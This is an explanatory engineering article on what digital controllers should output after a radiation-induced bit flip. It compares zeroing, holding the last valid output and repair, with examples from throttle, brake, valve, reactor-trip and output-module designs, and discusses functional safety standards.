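# What a Digital Controller Should Output After a Bit Flip: Zero, Hold or Repair

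## Bit flips in digital controllers and the choice of what to output

A digital controller is a small computer that controls a physical process, called the plant, such as an engine, a valve or an aircraft. In each cycle, called a sample, it reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to an actuator, the motor or valve that acts on the plant. The controller keeps a few numbers in memory between samples, and radiation or another disturbance can change a bit of that memory without damaging the hardware. This change is called an upset, also known as a bit flip or soft error. The controller usually keeps running afterwards, but its next command may be wrong, and the actuator still needs a command. An output policy is the rule that determines what the actuator receives when the controller's own result is invalid.

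*Reducing Critical Failures for Control Algorithms Using Executable Assertions* (Vinter, Aidemark and colleagues, 2001) studies a controller that keeps an engine at a set speed by turning a throttle valve between 0 and 70 degrees, with a new command every 15.4 milliseconds. The controller remembers one number, x, which is roughly the throttle angle that the engine has recently needed. Suppose that x is 40, stored in a register as the binary integer 0101000, and that between two samples a particle clears the bit worth 32, which changes x to 8. At the next sample the controller reads the engine speed correctly and does its arithmetic correctly, but it commands a nearly closed throttle. If a check catches the error, the valve closes, stays at 40 or moves to a recomputed angle, depending on what the designer chose beforehand. If no check catches it, the valve moves towards 8. Engineers call a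 wrong result that raises no alarm silent data corruption.

The real program stores x as a floating-point number, which has a sign, an exponent and a fraction, so the damage depends heavily on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the lowest fraction bit changes 40 by less than 0.00001 degrees. Flipping the lowest exponent bit turns 40 into 80, and flipping the highest exponent bit makes it practically zero.

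### How a particle flips a stored bit

A memory cell stores its bit as a voltage that a small loop of transistors holds in place. A fast particle that crosses the chip frees electric charge along its path. Charged particles do this directly, while neutrons do it through the secondary ions they produce in the material (*A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns*, 2025). The cell flips if the deposited charge exceeds a threshold called the critical charge (*On the likelihood of multiple bit upsets in logic circuits*, 2014). The new value is as stable as the old one, and nothing in the cell marks it as wrong.

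A bit flip in any single memory cell is very rare. *BEC* (Ko and Burgstaller, 2024) cites a satellite in low orbit whose memory had 2,128 single-bit upsets in 286 days, about seven a day. Aircraft fly lower and get less radiation, but *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, Belgium's space-weather centre, reports around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of the November 2025 solar storm. At that rate, a given 32-bit number would be hit about once in four million hours, but a fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each with a hundred such numbers in unprotected memory, would have a hit about every seven hours. After an A320 pitched down without any command in October 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to flight controls.

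Particles also strike the logic gates that do the arithmetic. A strike there produces a glitch, a brief false voltage pulse, which becomes a stored error only if a memory element captures it. Berg and LaBel (2016), in the NASA slides *New Developments in Error Detection and Correction Strategies for Critical Applications*, give three reasons why many glitches are never captured. The capacitance of the wiring can smooth the pulse away. The logic can block it, for instance when a gate's other input already decides the result. Delays along the path can also keep the pulse from disturbing the next stored value, because a flip-flop (a one-bit memory element) takes in a new value only at the tick of the clock. In the clockless circuits of *Soft-Error Characterization and Hardening Trade-offs in Static PCHB Asynchronous Circuits* (2026), however, the gates hold their own state through feedback,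 which can amplify a glitch and lock it in.

A captured glitch is often worse than a direct hit on a register, because one gate can feed several flip-flops. Rao and Desai (2016), in *Neutron induced strike*, simulated both cases. Of the strikes that caused an error, up to 50% of those on gates flipped several bits, compared with about 2% of those on registers. Errors in several bits are harder to detect, because a parity bit, the simplest check on stored data, catches one flipped bit but misses two.

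A flipped bit does no harm if the program overwrites it before reading it, and Ko and Burgstaller show that even a number in use has bits that the next operation discards. Vinter and colleagues measured how often a bit flip has no effect in the throttle controller. They ran the controller on Thor, a processor for space use, connected to a simulated engine. In each run they halted the processor at a randomly chosen instruction, inverted one randomly chosen bit out of 2,250 in its cache and registers, and let the program continue, up to a total of 650 samples or ten seconds.

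| What happened to the flip, in the runs of Vinter and colleagues | Runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program wrote over it and no trace remained | 5,733 | 61.7% |
| It was still there at the end but had not affected the output | 1,130 | 12.2% |
| The processor detected an error | 1,961 | 21.1% |
| Undetected wrong output, minor effect | 416 | 4.5% |
| Undetected wrong output, severe effect | 50 | 0.54% |

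About three in four flips had no visible effect. These proportions come from one processor running one very small program, and fewer flips would be harmless in a program that kept more live data in the cache. Ten seconds is also a short test, so some of the 1,130 dormant errors might have had an effect later.

### A controller as a machine with a state

The harm from a flip that does survive depends on what the wrong bit was for, and a standard way of writing controllers down makes this easy to see. Many controllers are finite-state machines: they are always in one of a fixed list of states and move between them by rule. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SecFSM*, define such a machine by six things:

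- a finite set of states S
- a set of inputs I
- a set of outputs O
- a start state s₀, which the machine enters on reset
- a transition rule, S × I → S, which picks the next state from the present state and the input
- an output rule

The output depends on the state alone in a Moore machine (S → O) and on both the state and the current input in a Mealy machine (S × I → O).

A controller that drives a valve from end to end might have four states: closed, opening, open and closing. Its inputs are the operator's request and two switches at the ends of the valve's travel, and its output is the motor command. A Moore machine runs the motor whenever the state is "opening", so the motor stops one sample after the end switch trips, whereas a Mealy machine can stop it in the same sample. If two bits encode the state, with 00 for closed and 01 for opening, an upset in the second bit makes a closed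 valve start to open. The machine then follows its normal rules from a state it should never have entered. *Fault-Tolerant Coding for State Machines* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2008) points out that an upset in the state register can also make a machine hang. Some encodings also leave spare bit patterns that represent no state.

The throttle controller looks different, since its memory is a number and not an entry in a list, but it has the same form. Let k count the samples, and write v(k) for what the controller reads, x(k) for what it remembers and u(k) for what it commands:

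x(k+1) = f(x(k), v(k))

u(k) = h(x(k), v(k))

Here f is the transition rule and h is the output rule. For the throttle, v(k) consists of the wanted speed r(k) and the measured speed y(k), and e(k) = r(k) − y(k) is the speed error. The program then computes

x(k+1) = x(k) + T·Kᵢ·e(k)

u(k) = Kₚ·e(k) + x(k), cut off at 0 and 70 degrees

where T is the time between samples and Kᵢ and Kₚ are fixed gains. Because e(k) appears in the second line, this is a Mealy machine. With Kₚ = 0 it would be a Moore machine. The number x adds up past errors, which is why engineers call this part of the controller the integrator.

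The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes use an elevator to make the same connection. A controller that tracks only which floor the elevator is at is a finite-state machine, while one that tracks the exact position so it can stop smoothly naturally uses real numbers as its state. A computer stores those numbers with finite precision, so strictly the second controller also has a finite, though very long, list of states. In practice, the two differ because numbers have a distance between them. An x that is wrong by one degree gives a command that is wrong by about one degree, but the states "closed" and "opening" are one bit apart and call for opposite commands.

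### Where a flip can land

A bit flip can occur in three places: the input v(k) or a temporary value used to compute the result, the stored state x(k), and the program itself, meaning the rules f and h with their constants.

A flip in the input or a temporary value makes one command wrong, and a fresh sensor reading replaces the bad one at the next sample. The flip can also leave a lasting error in the state x, because the transition rule uses the input too. If the throttle controller computes its speed error wrongly by d, the command is off for one sample, but x shifts by T·Kᵢ·d and stays shifted. *Exploiting Data Representation for Fault Tolerance* (2013) makes the general point that a transient flip can cause a persistent error, depending on how the program uses the value. With T at 0.0154 seconds and an ordinary gain, the shift is small for a modest d, but it may not be when the flip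 hits an exponent.

A flip in the stored state is worse, because every later sample starts from the wrong number. Most of the 50 severe failures in the throttle experiment came from flips in the part of the cache that held x. In 39 of the 50, the throttle angle was clearly wrong for more than one sample but then began to return to the correct course. Feedback causes this return, because a wrong angle changes the engine's speed, the speed error grows, and the integrator moves x back. In a run of a later version of the program, x jumped from about 10 degrees to 69, and the output took about a second, or some 65 samples, to settle.

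In the other 11 runs the throttle stuck at one end of its range until the run ended. The program's code suggests how this happened. Like many controllers of this type, it stops integrating while its output is at a limit, so that x does not grow without bound when the engine is too heavily loaded to respond. If a flip makes x enormous, the output goes to 70 degrees and stays there, because the program has switched off the integrator that would bring x back down. A finite-state machine may have nothing that returns it to the correct state after a flip. Ordinary hardware protection may not cover the place where the flip occurs. Daniels (2026) notes in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that the error-correcting memory typical of airliners does not cover a processor's cache and registers.

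The third place a bit can flip is in the program and its constants. A flip in the gain Kₚ, or in an instruction, spoils every sample until something reloads the correct copy. In a learned controller, where a trained neural network maps measurements to commands, the network's weights are constants of this kind. In programmable chips called FPGAs, a configuration memory defines the circuit itself, so a flip there can disconnect a wire. Berg and LaBel warn designers that fixing a configuration bit does not fix the state that the faulty circuit has computed in the meantime. That state must be repaired separately or reset.

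### Three answers, and where the rule can sit

The processor detected an error in 1,961 of the throttle runs, about four times as many as ended in an undetected wrong output. Vinter and colleagues stopped each of those runs at the moment of detection, so they did not record what the engine would have done next. A real engine keeps running, and its throttle needs a command 15.4 milliseconds later.

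Designers have three options when a bit flip makes a result invalid. Zeroing sends zero, or another fixed value that the designer considers safe, until the controller has a valid result again. Holding repeats the last output that passed the checks. Repair replaces the invalid result with a newly computed value, for example by restoring a saved copy of the state and recalculating from it.

Zeroing or holding the output changes only what the actuator receives. Berg and LaBel distinguish masking, which keeps an error from spreading, from correction, which restores the corrupted memory, and stress that a system can have either without the other. A controller that holds its output at 40 degrees while x remains 8 has masked the error but not corrected it, so the throttle will drop as soon as the hold ends.

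The rule can be implemented in several places. The simplest is the output logic, the same code or circuit that computes u(k). In Vinter and colleagues' revised program, a few lines return the previous angle if the new one is out of range and also reset x to its previous value. This adds almost no overhead, but the rule runs on the hardware that has just failed.

The output register, one step further out, is the memory element whose contents drive the actuator. It keeps its value until the next write, so blocking the write holds the output and clearing the register zeroes it. Upsets can hit this register too, so aviation guidance that Daniels reproduces includes rewriting such outputs every cycle, even if they have not changed.

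The rule can also be a mechanical property of the actuator. When the current stops, a valve with a return spring closes and a valve driven by a worm gear stays where it is, and neither needs a working computer to do so. Zero output therefore sends a spring-loaded valve to a particular position, and the designer should check which one.

Finally, a monitor outside the controller can apply the rule. It may be a watchdog timer, which acts when the controller fails to report on time, or a voter, which compares several copies of a result. The voter in *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (2025) works on the sensor side of a control system. It passes on each value with a validity flag and the value's age, so the receiver can recognise a stale value.

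Which output suits a given controller depends on the plant and the computer. The designer needs to know how far the process drifts under a zero command and under a frozen one, and what zero physically does to it. The designer also needs to know how long an outage (a run of consecutive samples with no valid output) lasts, whether the controller detects the fault, and how many commands go out before it does (the detection latency). The state from which the controller restarts matters too, since it may be a reset value, a saved copy or a state that is still wrong. Berg and LaBel also ask whether the people who write the requirements have defined failure at all. They note that working through an error state can count as correct operation, but only if this is clearly stated in the requirements.

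## The case for setting the output to zero

Engineers who favour zeroing argue that a controller that may be wrong should stop acting. After a flip in x, the throttle controller might command any angle from 0 to 70 degrees, and nobody can predict which. But a designer can work out the effect of no command beforehand, test it on the real plant and design for it. The plant should be built so that a spring, gravity or friction brings it to a harmless state when the commands stop.

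### The safe state

Much of this reasoning comes from functional safety, the engineering of electronic systems meant to prevent accidents. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the field's general standard, IEC 61508, and many industries have their own version, such as IEC 61511 for process plants. A 1997 draft of the IEC 61508 definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". The EUC, or equipment under control, is the plant, and safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. IEC 61511 has the same definition with "process" in place of "EUC", according to Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*.

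The definition concerns the plant and does not specify the controller's output. In *Safety Instrumented Systems*, Lundteigen (2026) distinguishes the plant's safe state from the safe state of each device, which depends on the plant's. A fail-safe valve usually closes when it loses power, but Rausand and Lundteigen (2017) note in *Solutions for problems* that a valve meant to release pressure should open instead.

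IEC 61511 requires the designer to write these choices down. The list that Lundteigen (2026) reproduces in *Functional Safety* includes the safe state for each safety function, the action to take when the system detects a fault in itself, how to reset the function after a shutdown, and states that are safe separately but dangerous together. For instance, closing a tank's outlet may protect the equipment downstream, and opening its inlet may keep the tank from running dry, but doing both overfills it.

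IEC left the phrase "fail safe" out of its 1997 draft on the grounds that the idea suits fairly simple systems with well-defined ways of failing, while the standard also covers very complex ones. In the second edition, IEC (2010) still did not use the phrase explicitly but accepted the principle, provided that the design meets the standard's other requirements. The concern applies to bit flips because a relay can fail in only a handful of ways, while a flip in the throttle experiment could hit any of 2,250 bits.

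### De-energise-to-trip

Engineers usually make a plant rest safely by having the loss of power trigger the protective action, called a trip. Under this principle, de-energise-to-trip, the equipment stays powered in normal operation, and removing the power trips it.

Westinghouse pressurised-water reactors shut down by removing power. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes the signal path. When an instrument reading crosses its limit, relays switch in two separate sets of logic, called trains. In each train, a logic card checks whether enough relays have switched and, if so, sends a trip signal to the undervoltage driver card. That card feeds a coil in the reactor trip breaker, and the breaker opens when the coil loses power. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, the open breakers cut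 power to the control rod drives, and the rods fall into the core. The rods would also fall if the power supply to the drives failed.

The principle protects only against faults that remove power. The NRC's *IN 85-18* (1985) warned reactor operators that the driver cards could fail by short circuit, and that one such failure would remove the redundancy of a reactor's automatic trip. The NRC reported that Westinghouse later offered a modified card with a fusible link in series with the output. A short circuit, which used to block a trip, now causes one by opening the link and cutting power to the coil, so the breaker opens.

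A bit flip is more like the short circuit than the dead power supply, because the controller keeps its power and continues to drive its outputs, but with wrong values. Something has to detect the error and remove the command, so zeroing can be no more reliable than the detection.

### A correct output or none

Computer engineers call this ideal the fail-silent model, in which a controller gives either the correct output or no output at all. Any output that reaches the actuator is then correct, and a backup can take over when the output stops. Vinter, Johansson and colleagues note in *On the Design of Robust Integrators for Fail-Bounded Control Systems* that fail-silence requires perfect error detection. The software methods that aim for it, such as running every calculation twice and comparing the results, often at least double the code or the running time.

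The throttle controller of the earlier experiment, which had only the processor's built-in checks, fell well short of this. In 2,427 runs, either the processor detected an error or a wrong output went unnoticed. The latter happened in 466 of these runs (19%). Most of the unnoticed errors had only a minor effect on the throttle. They still count as failures under the fail-silent model, but the cheaper fail-bounded model allows small errors.

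Functional safety puts a number on detection. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that a system's self-tests find:

DC = λ_DD / λ_D

Here λ_D is the rate of dangerous failures, which would stop the safety function from working, and λ_DD is the rate of those that the tests detect. Lundteigen puts typical coverage at 80–99% for safety controllers, 70–90% for sensors and often zero for shutdown valves. A mechanism, such as a spring, makes up for this by moving the valve to the safe state when it fails.

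Raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts the rate of undetected dangerous failures by a factor of ten. Suppose that a controller would fail dangerously once in 200,000 hours. With 90% coverage, an undetected dangerous failure occurs once in 2 million hours, and with 99% coverage once in 20 million. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. Level 3, the second strictest, allows less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of continuous operation, which this controller achieves with 99% coverage but not with 90%.

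The standard also limits how far a designer may rely on a single controller, whatever the calculated failure rate. The measure here is the safe failure fraction (SFF), which adds the rate λ_S of failures that lead to the safe state by themselves, and uses λ_DU for dangerous failures that go undetected:

SFF = (λ_DD + λ_S) / (λ_DU + λ_DD + λ_S)

For level 3, one controller without a duplicate needs a fraction above 99%. According to Lundteigen, a detected dangerous failure counts toward this fraction only if someone resolves it quickly compared with the time available to deal with the hazard, or if the detection forces the system into its safe state. Zeroing the output is therefore one way to make a detected failure count. The percentages cover faults of every kind, though, so 99% coverage on a certificate does not mean that the controller catches 99% of bit flips.

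### Three meanings of zero

People who argue about zeroing the output often mean different things by zero. One meaning is no power at the actuator. For electric drives, the standard version is Safe Torque Off, which keeps force-producing power from the motor. Schneider Electric classes it as an uncontrolled stop because nothing brakes the motor. A related function, Safe Stop 1, slows the motor before cutting the power, but it needs a working controller to slow the motor.

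Zero often has another meaning in control theory, where a command can stand for a deviation from the operating point, the steady setting that keeps the plant where it should be. Schenato's *To zero or to hold control inputs in lossy networked control systems?* studies controllers whose commands travel over a network that sometimes loses them. Schenato suspected that other researchers had chosen zeroing mainly because it simplified the equations, but he added that the choice is less odd than it seems, since the best input for a stable loop in steady state is zero. In his model the target is also zero, so a plant that has reached its target stays there when the input is zero.

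The last is a safe value that the designer fixes for each output. It may be 0, 100% or anything between.

Suppose a pump draws 4 litres a second from a tank with a cross-section of 2 square metres, and the inlet valve lets in 0.1 litres a second for each percentage point of opening. The valve must then be 40% open to keep the level steady. If the controller fails while the level is on target, the result depends on what the designer meant by zero.

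| Meaning of "zero" | Valve opening | Disturbance | Level after one minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No power, and a spring closes the valve | 0% | 40 points | 12 cm lower |
| Zero deviation from the operating point | 40% | none | unchanged |
| Fixed safe value, if running dry is the danger | 100% | 60 points | 18 cm higher |
| Fixed safe value, if overflow is the danger | 0% | 40 points | 12 cm lower |

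Zero deviation looks best here, but only because the tank was already at rest. If the pump had sped up a little and the controller had opened the valve to 43% to match, a return to 40% would lower the level by 9 millimetres a minute. To send zero deviation, the controller also has to know the operating point. In the throttle controller the operating point is x itself, because u(k) equals x(k) when the speed error is zero, so sending "zero deviation" after a flip in x would send the corrupted number. The designer would have to store a nominal angle elsewhere, and that angle would be wrong whenever the engine's load changed.

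The effect of a zero also depends on where in the controller it is applied. Vinter and colleagues check whether the input to their integrator is within its possible range and, if not, replace it with zero for one sample. The integrator then adds nothing, so zeroing its input has the same effect as holding its output.

### Gating each output

In a finite-state machine, zeroing takes one extra signal, here called valid, which is 1 only while every check passes. Let hᵢ be the machine's normal rule for output i, and sᵢ the safe value that the designer has chosen for it. Then

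uᵢ(k) = hᵢ(x(k), v(k)) if valid(k) = 1

uᵢ(k) = sᵢ if valid(k) = 0

Engineers call this output gating, and it takes one logic gate per on/off output. If the output's safe value is off, an AND gate combines it with the valid signal, and if the safe value is on, an OR gate combines it with the inverse of valid.

Suppose the four-state valve controller has a motor output with safe value 0 and an alarm lamp with safe value 1. If a parity check catches the flip from closed (00) to opening (01) before the output changes, valid drops to 0, the motor stays off and the lamp lights. The register still contains 01, so valid must stay at 0 until something resets the machine. An upset can also hit the valid signal. A change from 1 to 0 causes a needless stop, but a change from 0 to 1 does harm only if the gate is already blocking another error.

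Lundteigen describes a sturdier form of gating in NSB-94, a Norwegian railway signalling system. Two safety controllers each drive their own set of relays in the circuit that feeds the green lamp. Both must send a high signal to light it, so a bit flip confined to one controller can turn the lamp off but not on. The controllers also read back the relay positions and measure the lamp current, and a watchdog on each controller cuts the power if it finds a fault. However, Rausand and Lundteigen stress that the red lamp's circuit must keep its power, since a signal with every output at zero would be dark.

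This kind of gating stops the plant more often than necessary. Lundteigen accepts that fail-safe devices may cause more spurious trips (shutdowns without a real hazard) and treats them as a consequence of putting safety before production. Designers can reduce them with redundancy. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, reactor protection systems have several sensors and trip channels partly so that one failed part does not shut the reactor down. A process plant's shutdown system also faces a real demand less than once a year, so it can stop everything and wait for a reset. A throttle controller that has just lost one result may have a good one 15.4 milliseconds later, so stopping the engine would be a drastic response. It could instead zero the output for a single sample, but Schenato found that neither zeroing nor holding is always better when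 commands go missing at random.

### Plants with no safe rest

All of this assumes that the plant has a safe state at rest, and some plants do not. A fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, has to keep flying whatever happens to the computers. Lundteigen gives its safe state as flying on to the nearest defined airport. A nuclear plant needs its cooling water to keep running, even though its control rods can safely drop. Some chemical processes have to continue until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could let it run away. A note to the definition of a safe state in the 1997 IEC draft says that some safe states exist only while the plant is continuously controlled.

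A protective action can be dangerous at the wrong moment. A blowout preventer sits on top of an oil or gas well during drilling and can seal it in an emergency by shearing through any pipe or tool inside. Rausand and Lundteigen cite it as a case for the opposite principle, energise-to-trip, in which the device acts only when it receives power. An accidental power loss then leaves the well as it was, and the crew can move the tools out of the way or try heavier drilling mud first.

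Defenders of zeroing have two replies. The first is that a backup can take over. For fly-by-wire, Rausand and Lundteigen recommend a design that keeps operating after a fault, since many modern aircraft are almost impossible to fly without automatic systems. Each computer in such a design can still follow the zeroing rule, so that a faulty one goes silent and a healthy one supplies the command. A backup can replace a silent computer more easily than it can overrule one that is still sending wrong commands. But the aircraft's safety then depends on how soon the backup takes over and whether its own state is correct.

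The other reply is to choose a different safe value. A cooling pump can run at full speed whenever valid is 0, provided that it has electricity. Lundteigen notes that equipment that cannot fail safe by itself needs extra supplies such as local batteries. Where no single state is safe in every situation, she recommends the one that suits the most critical operating mode. A fixed value works well for a pump because one constant command is enough for the whole outage, but an aircraft in turbulence needs commands that change with its motion, which no fixed value can provide.

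## The case for holding the last valid output

Engineers who favour holding argue that a command usually changes little between samples, because a controller normally runs much faster than its plant can move. If the throttle controller sent 40 degrees 15.4 milliseconds ago and has just lost its new result, the right angle is probably still near 40. Repeating the old command takes one stored value and no calculation. Sending zero would swing the throttle towards closed and, if the next result is good, back again one sample later.

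Every digital controller already holds its output between samples, because the actuator needs a continuous command and the controller computes one only at intervals. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (2025) calls this by its standard name, a zero-order hold. Holding the last valid output through one invalid result lengthens a single interval from 15.4 to 30.8 milliseconds, and a well-designed loop normally has enough margin for that.

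For part of the command, a designer can calculate the largest error that holding the last value can cause. In *Software Mechanisms for Tolerating Soft Errors in an Automotive Brake-Controller*, Skarin and Karlsson calculated the most that the integrator of a prototype electronic brake can change in one sample, given that the range of the sensor electronics limits its input. They used this maximum to detect corrupted values, but it also limits the error from keeping the old integrator value for one sample.

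The proportional part, Kₚ·e(k), has no such limit, because it jumps whenever the requested speed changes. In the throttle experiment, the requested speed jumped from 2,000 to 3,000 rpm halfway through each run. Holding the last output at that sample would have delayed the response by 15.4 milliseconds, but the jump occurred at only one sample in 650.

### The hold register

To hold an output, the controller must check each new command before sending it to the actuator. It computes u(k) in temporary storage and copies the result to the output register only if the checks pass. Otherwise the register keeps its old contents. The controller must also update its own memory only after the checks pass. In one scheme in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021), a controller that misses an update keeps its old state and either zeroes or repeats its output.

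A counter then records the age of the output, meaning how many samples have passed since the last valid one. Let a(k) be the age, N the age limit, o(k) what the actuator receives and s the safe value. When the result is valid,

o(k) = u(k) and a(k) = 0

When it is invalid, the age goes up by one, a(k) = a(k−1) + 1, and

o(k) = o(k−1) if a(k) ≤ N

o(k) = s if a(k) > N

With N = 3 and the throttle at 40 degrees, the actuator receives 40 for three invalid samples. If the fourth is also invalid, the actuator receives the safe value, 61.6 milliseconds after the last valid command. Setting N to 0 turns the rule into plain zeroing, and removing the limit gives an indefinite hold.

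An upset can also corrupt the counter. A bit flip that changes the age from 3 to 1 lengthens the hold by two samples, and one that sets a high bit ends it early. It is worse if the controller stops running altogether, because it no longer updates the counter or writes to the register, and the output stays frozen whatever N is. The time limit is therefore often better placed in a separate device.

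### A voter that reports the age of its output

*A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* gives a complete design for a hold of this kind on the sensor side of the loop. Ali, Babu and John designed the voter for avionics. Several sensors measure the same quantity, and in each cycle the voter passes one reading to the controller. The design assumes that the quantity changes little from one cycle to the next.

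A healthy sensor may be wrong by up to δ, so if two readings differ by more than 2δ, at least one of the sensors is faulty. The voter compares the readings, takes account of each sensor's report on its own health, and normally outputs the reading of one chosen sensor, the prime unit. If the prime unit looks faulty in some cycle, the voter repeats its previous output and adds one to the age. It does this even if the other sensors are healthy, because their readings differ slightly and switching sensors at every temporary fault would make the controller's input jump.

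The designer sets a persistence limit, P, which is the number of consecutive faulty cycles at which the voter permanently shuts out a sensor. If P is 4 and the prime sensor is faulty for three cycles or fewer, the held reading's age reaches 3 at most, and the live reading returns when the sensor recovers. In the fourth consecutive faulty cycle, the voter shuts that sensor out, switches to a healthy one and resets the age to 0.

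If the voter cannot tell whether any of the other sensors is healthy, it marks its output "unidentifiable" and keeps holding the last valid value in case the problem passes. Each remaining sensor must either recover or reach the four-cycle limit, so the held value is never more than 2(P − 1) cycles old, or 6 cycles here. Once too few sensors remain, the voter permanently marks its output invalid. The old value stays in place, and the controller has to decide what to do with it.

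These limits also show how wrong a held reading can be. As long as no more sensors fail at once than the designer assumed, any reading that the voter accepts is within 3δ of the truth when the sensor takes it. If the quantity then changes by at most D per cycle, a reading of age a is within

3δ + a·D

With P at 4, that is 3δ + 3D while the output counts as valid and 3δ + 6D while it is unidentifiable. The voter's design does not determine D, so the designer has to get it from knowledge of the plant.

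Ali, Babu and John used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the voter meets its requirements, and they generated the running code from the same definitions. The code has 362 lines and takes about 3 milliseconds per cycle on a laptop. The proof assumes that only the sensors fail, so it does not cover a bit flip in the voter's own stored output or in its age counter.

Holding a measurement also differs from holding a command, because the controller behind the voter keeps computing. If the throttle controller received a frozen speed 100 rpm below the target, it would add to x at every sample and keep opening the throttle, whereas a held command would leave the throttle where it was.

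### A setting on the output module

In factories and process plants, a separate output module often turns the controller's numbers into voltages and currents. The module can act when the controller stops communicating, and manufacturers let the engineer choose how. The choices appear in Beckhoff's *Watchdog function*, Rockwell Automation's *Pt0x*, Schneider Electric's *Configuring the Fallback Behavior* and Siemens' *SIMATIC S7-1500/ET 200MP DQ 8x24VDC/2A HF Digital Output Module* (2018).

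| Module | What triggers the setting | Choices | Time limit on a hold | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beckhoff, analog | New data stop arriving | Hold first, then a fixed value, a ramp to that value, or the last value | Up to 65 s before the chosen value applies | Fixed value of 0 |
| Rockwell Automation, digital | Communication fails | Off, on or hold | None, or 1, 2, 5 or 10 s and then on or off | Off |
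| Schneider Electric, expansion modules | Communication fails | Hold, or a fixed 0 or 1 | None | 0 for the fixed value |
| Siemens, pulse-width outputs | Processor stops or connection breaks | Off or last value | None | Off |

*Internal value Operating modes of the analog outputs, individually configurable* (2022) lists similar options for ABB's analog modules, which can hold the last value indefinitely, or for 5 or 10 seconds before the output turns off. Some modules change the output gradually at the end of a hold. Beckhoff's ramp moves it from the last valid value to the fixed one at a set rate, and Rockwell Automation's *Configure output states on a analog output module* also describes a ramp. When communication returns, ABB's S800 modules leave their outputs unchanged until valid values arrive, according to *I/O Module Functionality*.

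An engineer can get a longer or shorter hold than intended. On the Rockwell module the default duration is "forever", so selecting "hold" and changing nothing else gives an unlimited hold, and the module ignores the final state. Beckhoff's timer counts modulo 65 seconds, so a setting of 70 seconds produces a hold of 5 seconds.

The choice is usually a separate setting for each output, which makes sense because manufacturers do not know what their customers will connect, and one module may drive both a cooling pump and a heater. Holding is an option even on safety equipment. Rockwell Automation's *Shutdown Templates* allows on, off or hold for each output, but requires every safety-critical output to use the setting that puts the process in its safe state. Where these manuals give a default, it is zero or off, which suggests that manufacturers consider zeroing the better choice for a plant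 they know nothing about. The manuals do not report how often engineers change the default.

They also have little bearing on bit flips. The triggers are a stopped processor or a broken connection, not a corrupted command that arrives on time. Even the shortest Rockwell limit, one second, equals about 65 samples of the throttle controller, so a hold of one or two samples has to come from the controller's own output logic.

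### Commands that should not last

The most obvious objection to holding a command is that the actuator stops responding to new measurements, even though the sensors may be working perfectly. In the throttle experiment, Vinter and colleagues varied the engine's load much as a hilly road would, and a throttle angle held from the foot of a hill would let the engine slow down on the climb. Zeroing ignores measurements too, but its effect is known beforehand, whereas a hold keeps whatever command was in force, provided that command was not corrupted.

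The held command may be extreme. A controller often sends a very large command briefly to get the plant moving, then reduces it over later samples. If the fault comes before that reduction, the hold keeps the throttle wide open or the brake fully on. Skarin and Karlsson saw bit flips in the brake's integrator push the actuator command to its limit for several seconds, which they counted as a critical failure. Those were undetected flips, not holds, but a wheel would react the same way to a held full-brake command.

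Skarin and Karlsson divide critical brake failures into loss of braking, unintended braking and a permanently locked wheel. A long hold can cause any of these, depending on when it starts. If the driver has not yet pressed the pedal, the car will not brake when they do, and if the driver has just released it, the car keeps braking. A hold at full force can lock the wheel. A long zero output causes only loss of braking, but that is still critical because their controller was meant for a car with no hydraulic backup.

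Holding the last output also causes problems when a finite-state machine takes a momentary action. Suppose a state machine on a packaging line opens a glue nozzle for one 10-millisecond sample and then moves to its next state. If the next result is invalid and the output module holds for a second, the nozzle delivers about a hundred times the intended amount of glue. Similarly, if a hold begins while the four-state valve controller is in its "opening" state, the motor can keep running after the end switch trips.

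The usual argument for holding is weaker here than for a throttle, because a wrong guess is completely wrong. The previous output is still the best guess in most samples, since most machines stay in one state for many samples at a time.

Manufacturers differ on outputs that send pulses. Schneider Electric's *Controller States and Output Behavior* describes a setting that keeps outputs at their current values when the controller stops, but it excludes pulse trains and pulse-width outputs, which always go to 0. Siemens lets a pulse-width output keep its last value. Each choice suits some loads. A pulse train often drives a motor one step per pulse, so continuing it would keep the motor moving. A pulse-width output switches on and off rapidly to deliver a fraction of full power. Siemens suggests using one for heating, where keeping the last fraction for a while may do less harm than switching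 the heat off.

### Setting the limit

Defenders of holding answer all of these objections by limiting how long a value is held and choosing the limit, N, separately for each output. An output that sends short pulses can have N = 0, so it goes straight to its safe value, while a throttle may have a limit of a few samples and a slow tank valve a limit of many seconds.

The limit should be long enough to cover the outages the designer expects. If the controller computes a good result at the next sample, N = 1 is enough. Some errors take longer to recover from. For example, Skarin and Karlsson's controller restarts its whole program after an error in the stack pointer, the register that keeps track of the program's working memory. If a restart took half a second, a controller with the throttle's sample time would need N = 33 to cover it.

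The plant limits how long the controller can hold its last valid output. In the tank example, the inlet valve lets in up to 10 litres a second and the tank has a cross-section of 2 square metres. Suppose the danger is overflow, the water is 20 centimetres below the rim, and the worst disturbance is the pump stopping. If the controller fails with the valve fully open, the level rises by 5 millimetres a second and the tank overflows in 40 seconds. If the valve takes 10 seconds to close at a steady rate, the level rises another 25 millimetres while it closes, so the hold must end within 35 seconds. With the valve held at 40% open, the hold could last about 98 seconds.

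The designer can use 35 seconds for every case or make the limit depend on the held value, with a short hold near the ends of the range and a longer one in the middle. The second option addresses the danger of freezing the output at an extreme. If the plant's hold limit is shorter than the expected outage, the designer needs a backup controller or a different safe value. The designer also has to decide how to check the first value accepted after a hold, a step that went wrong on Qantas flight 72 in 2008.

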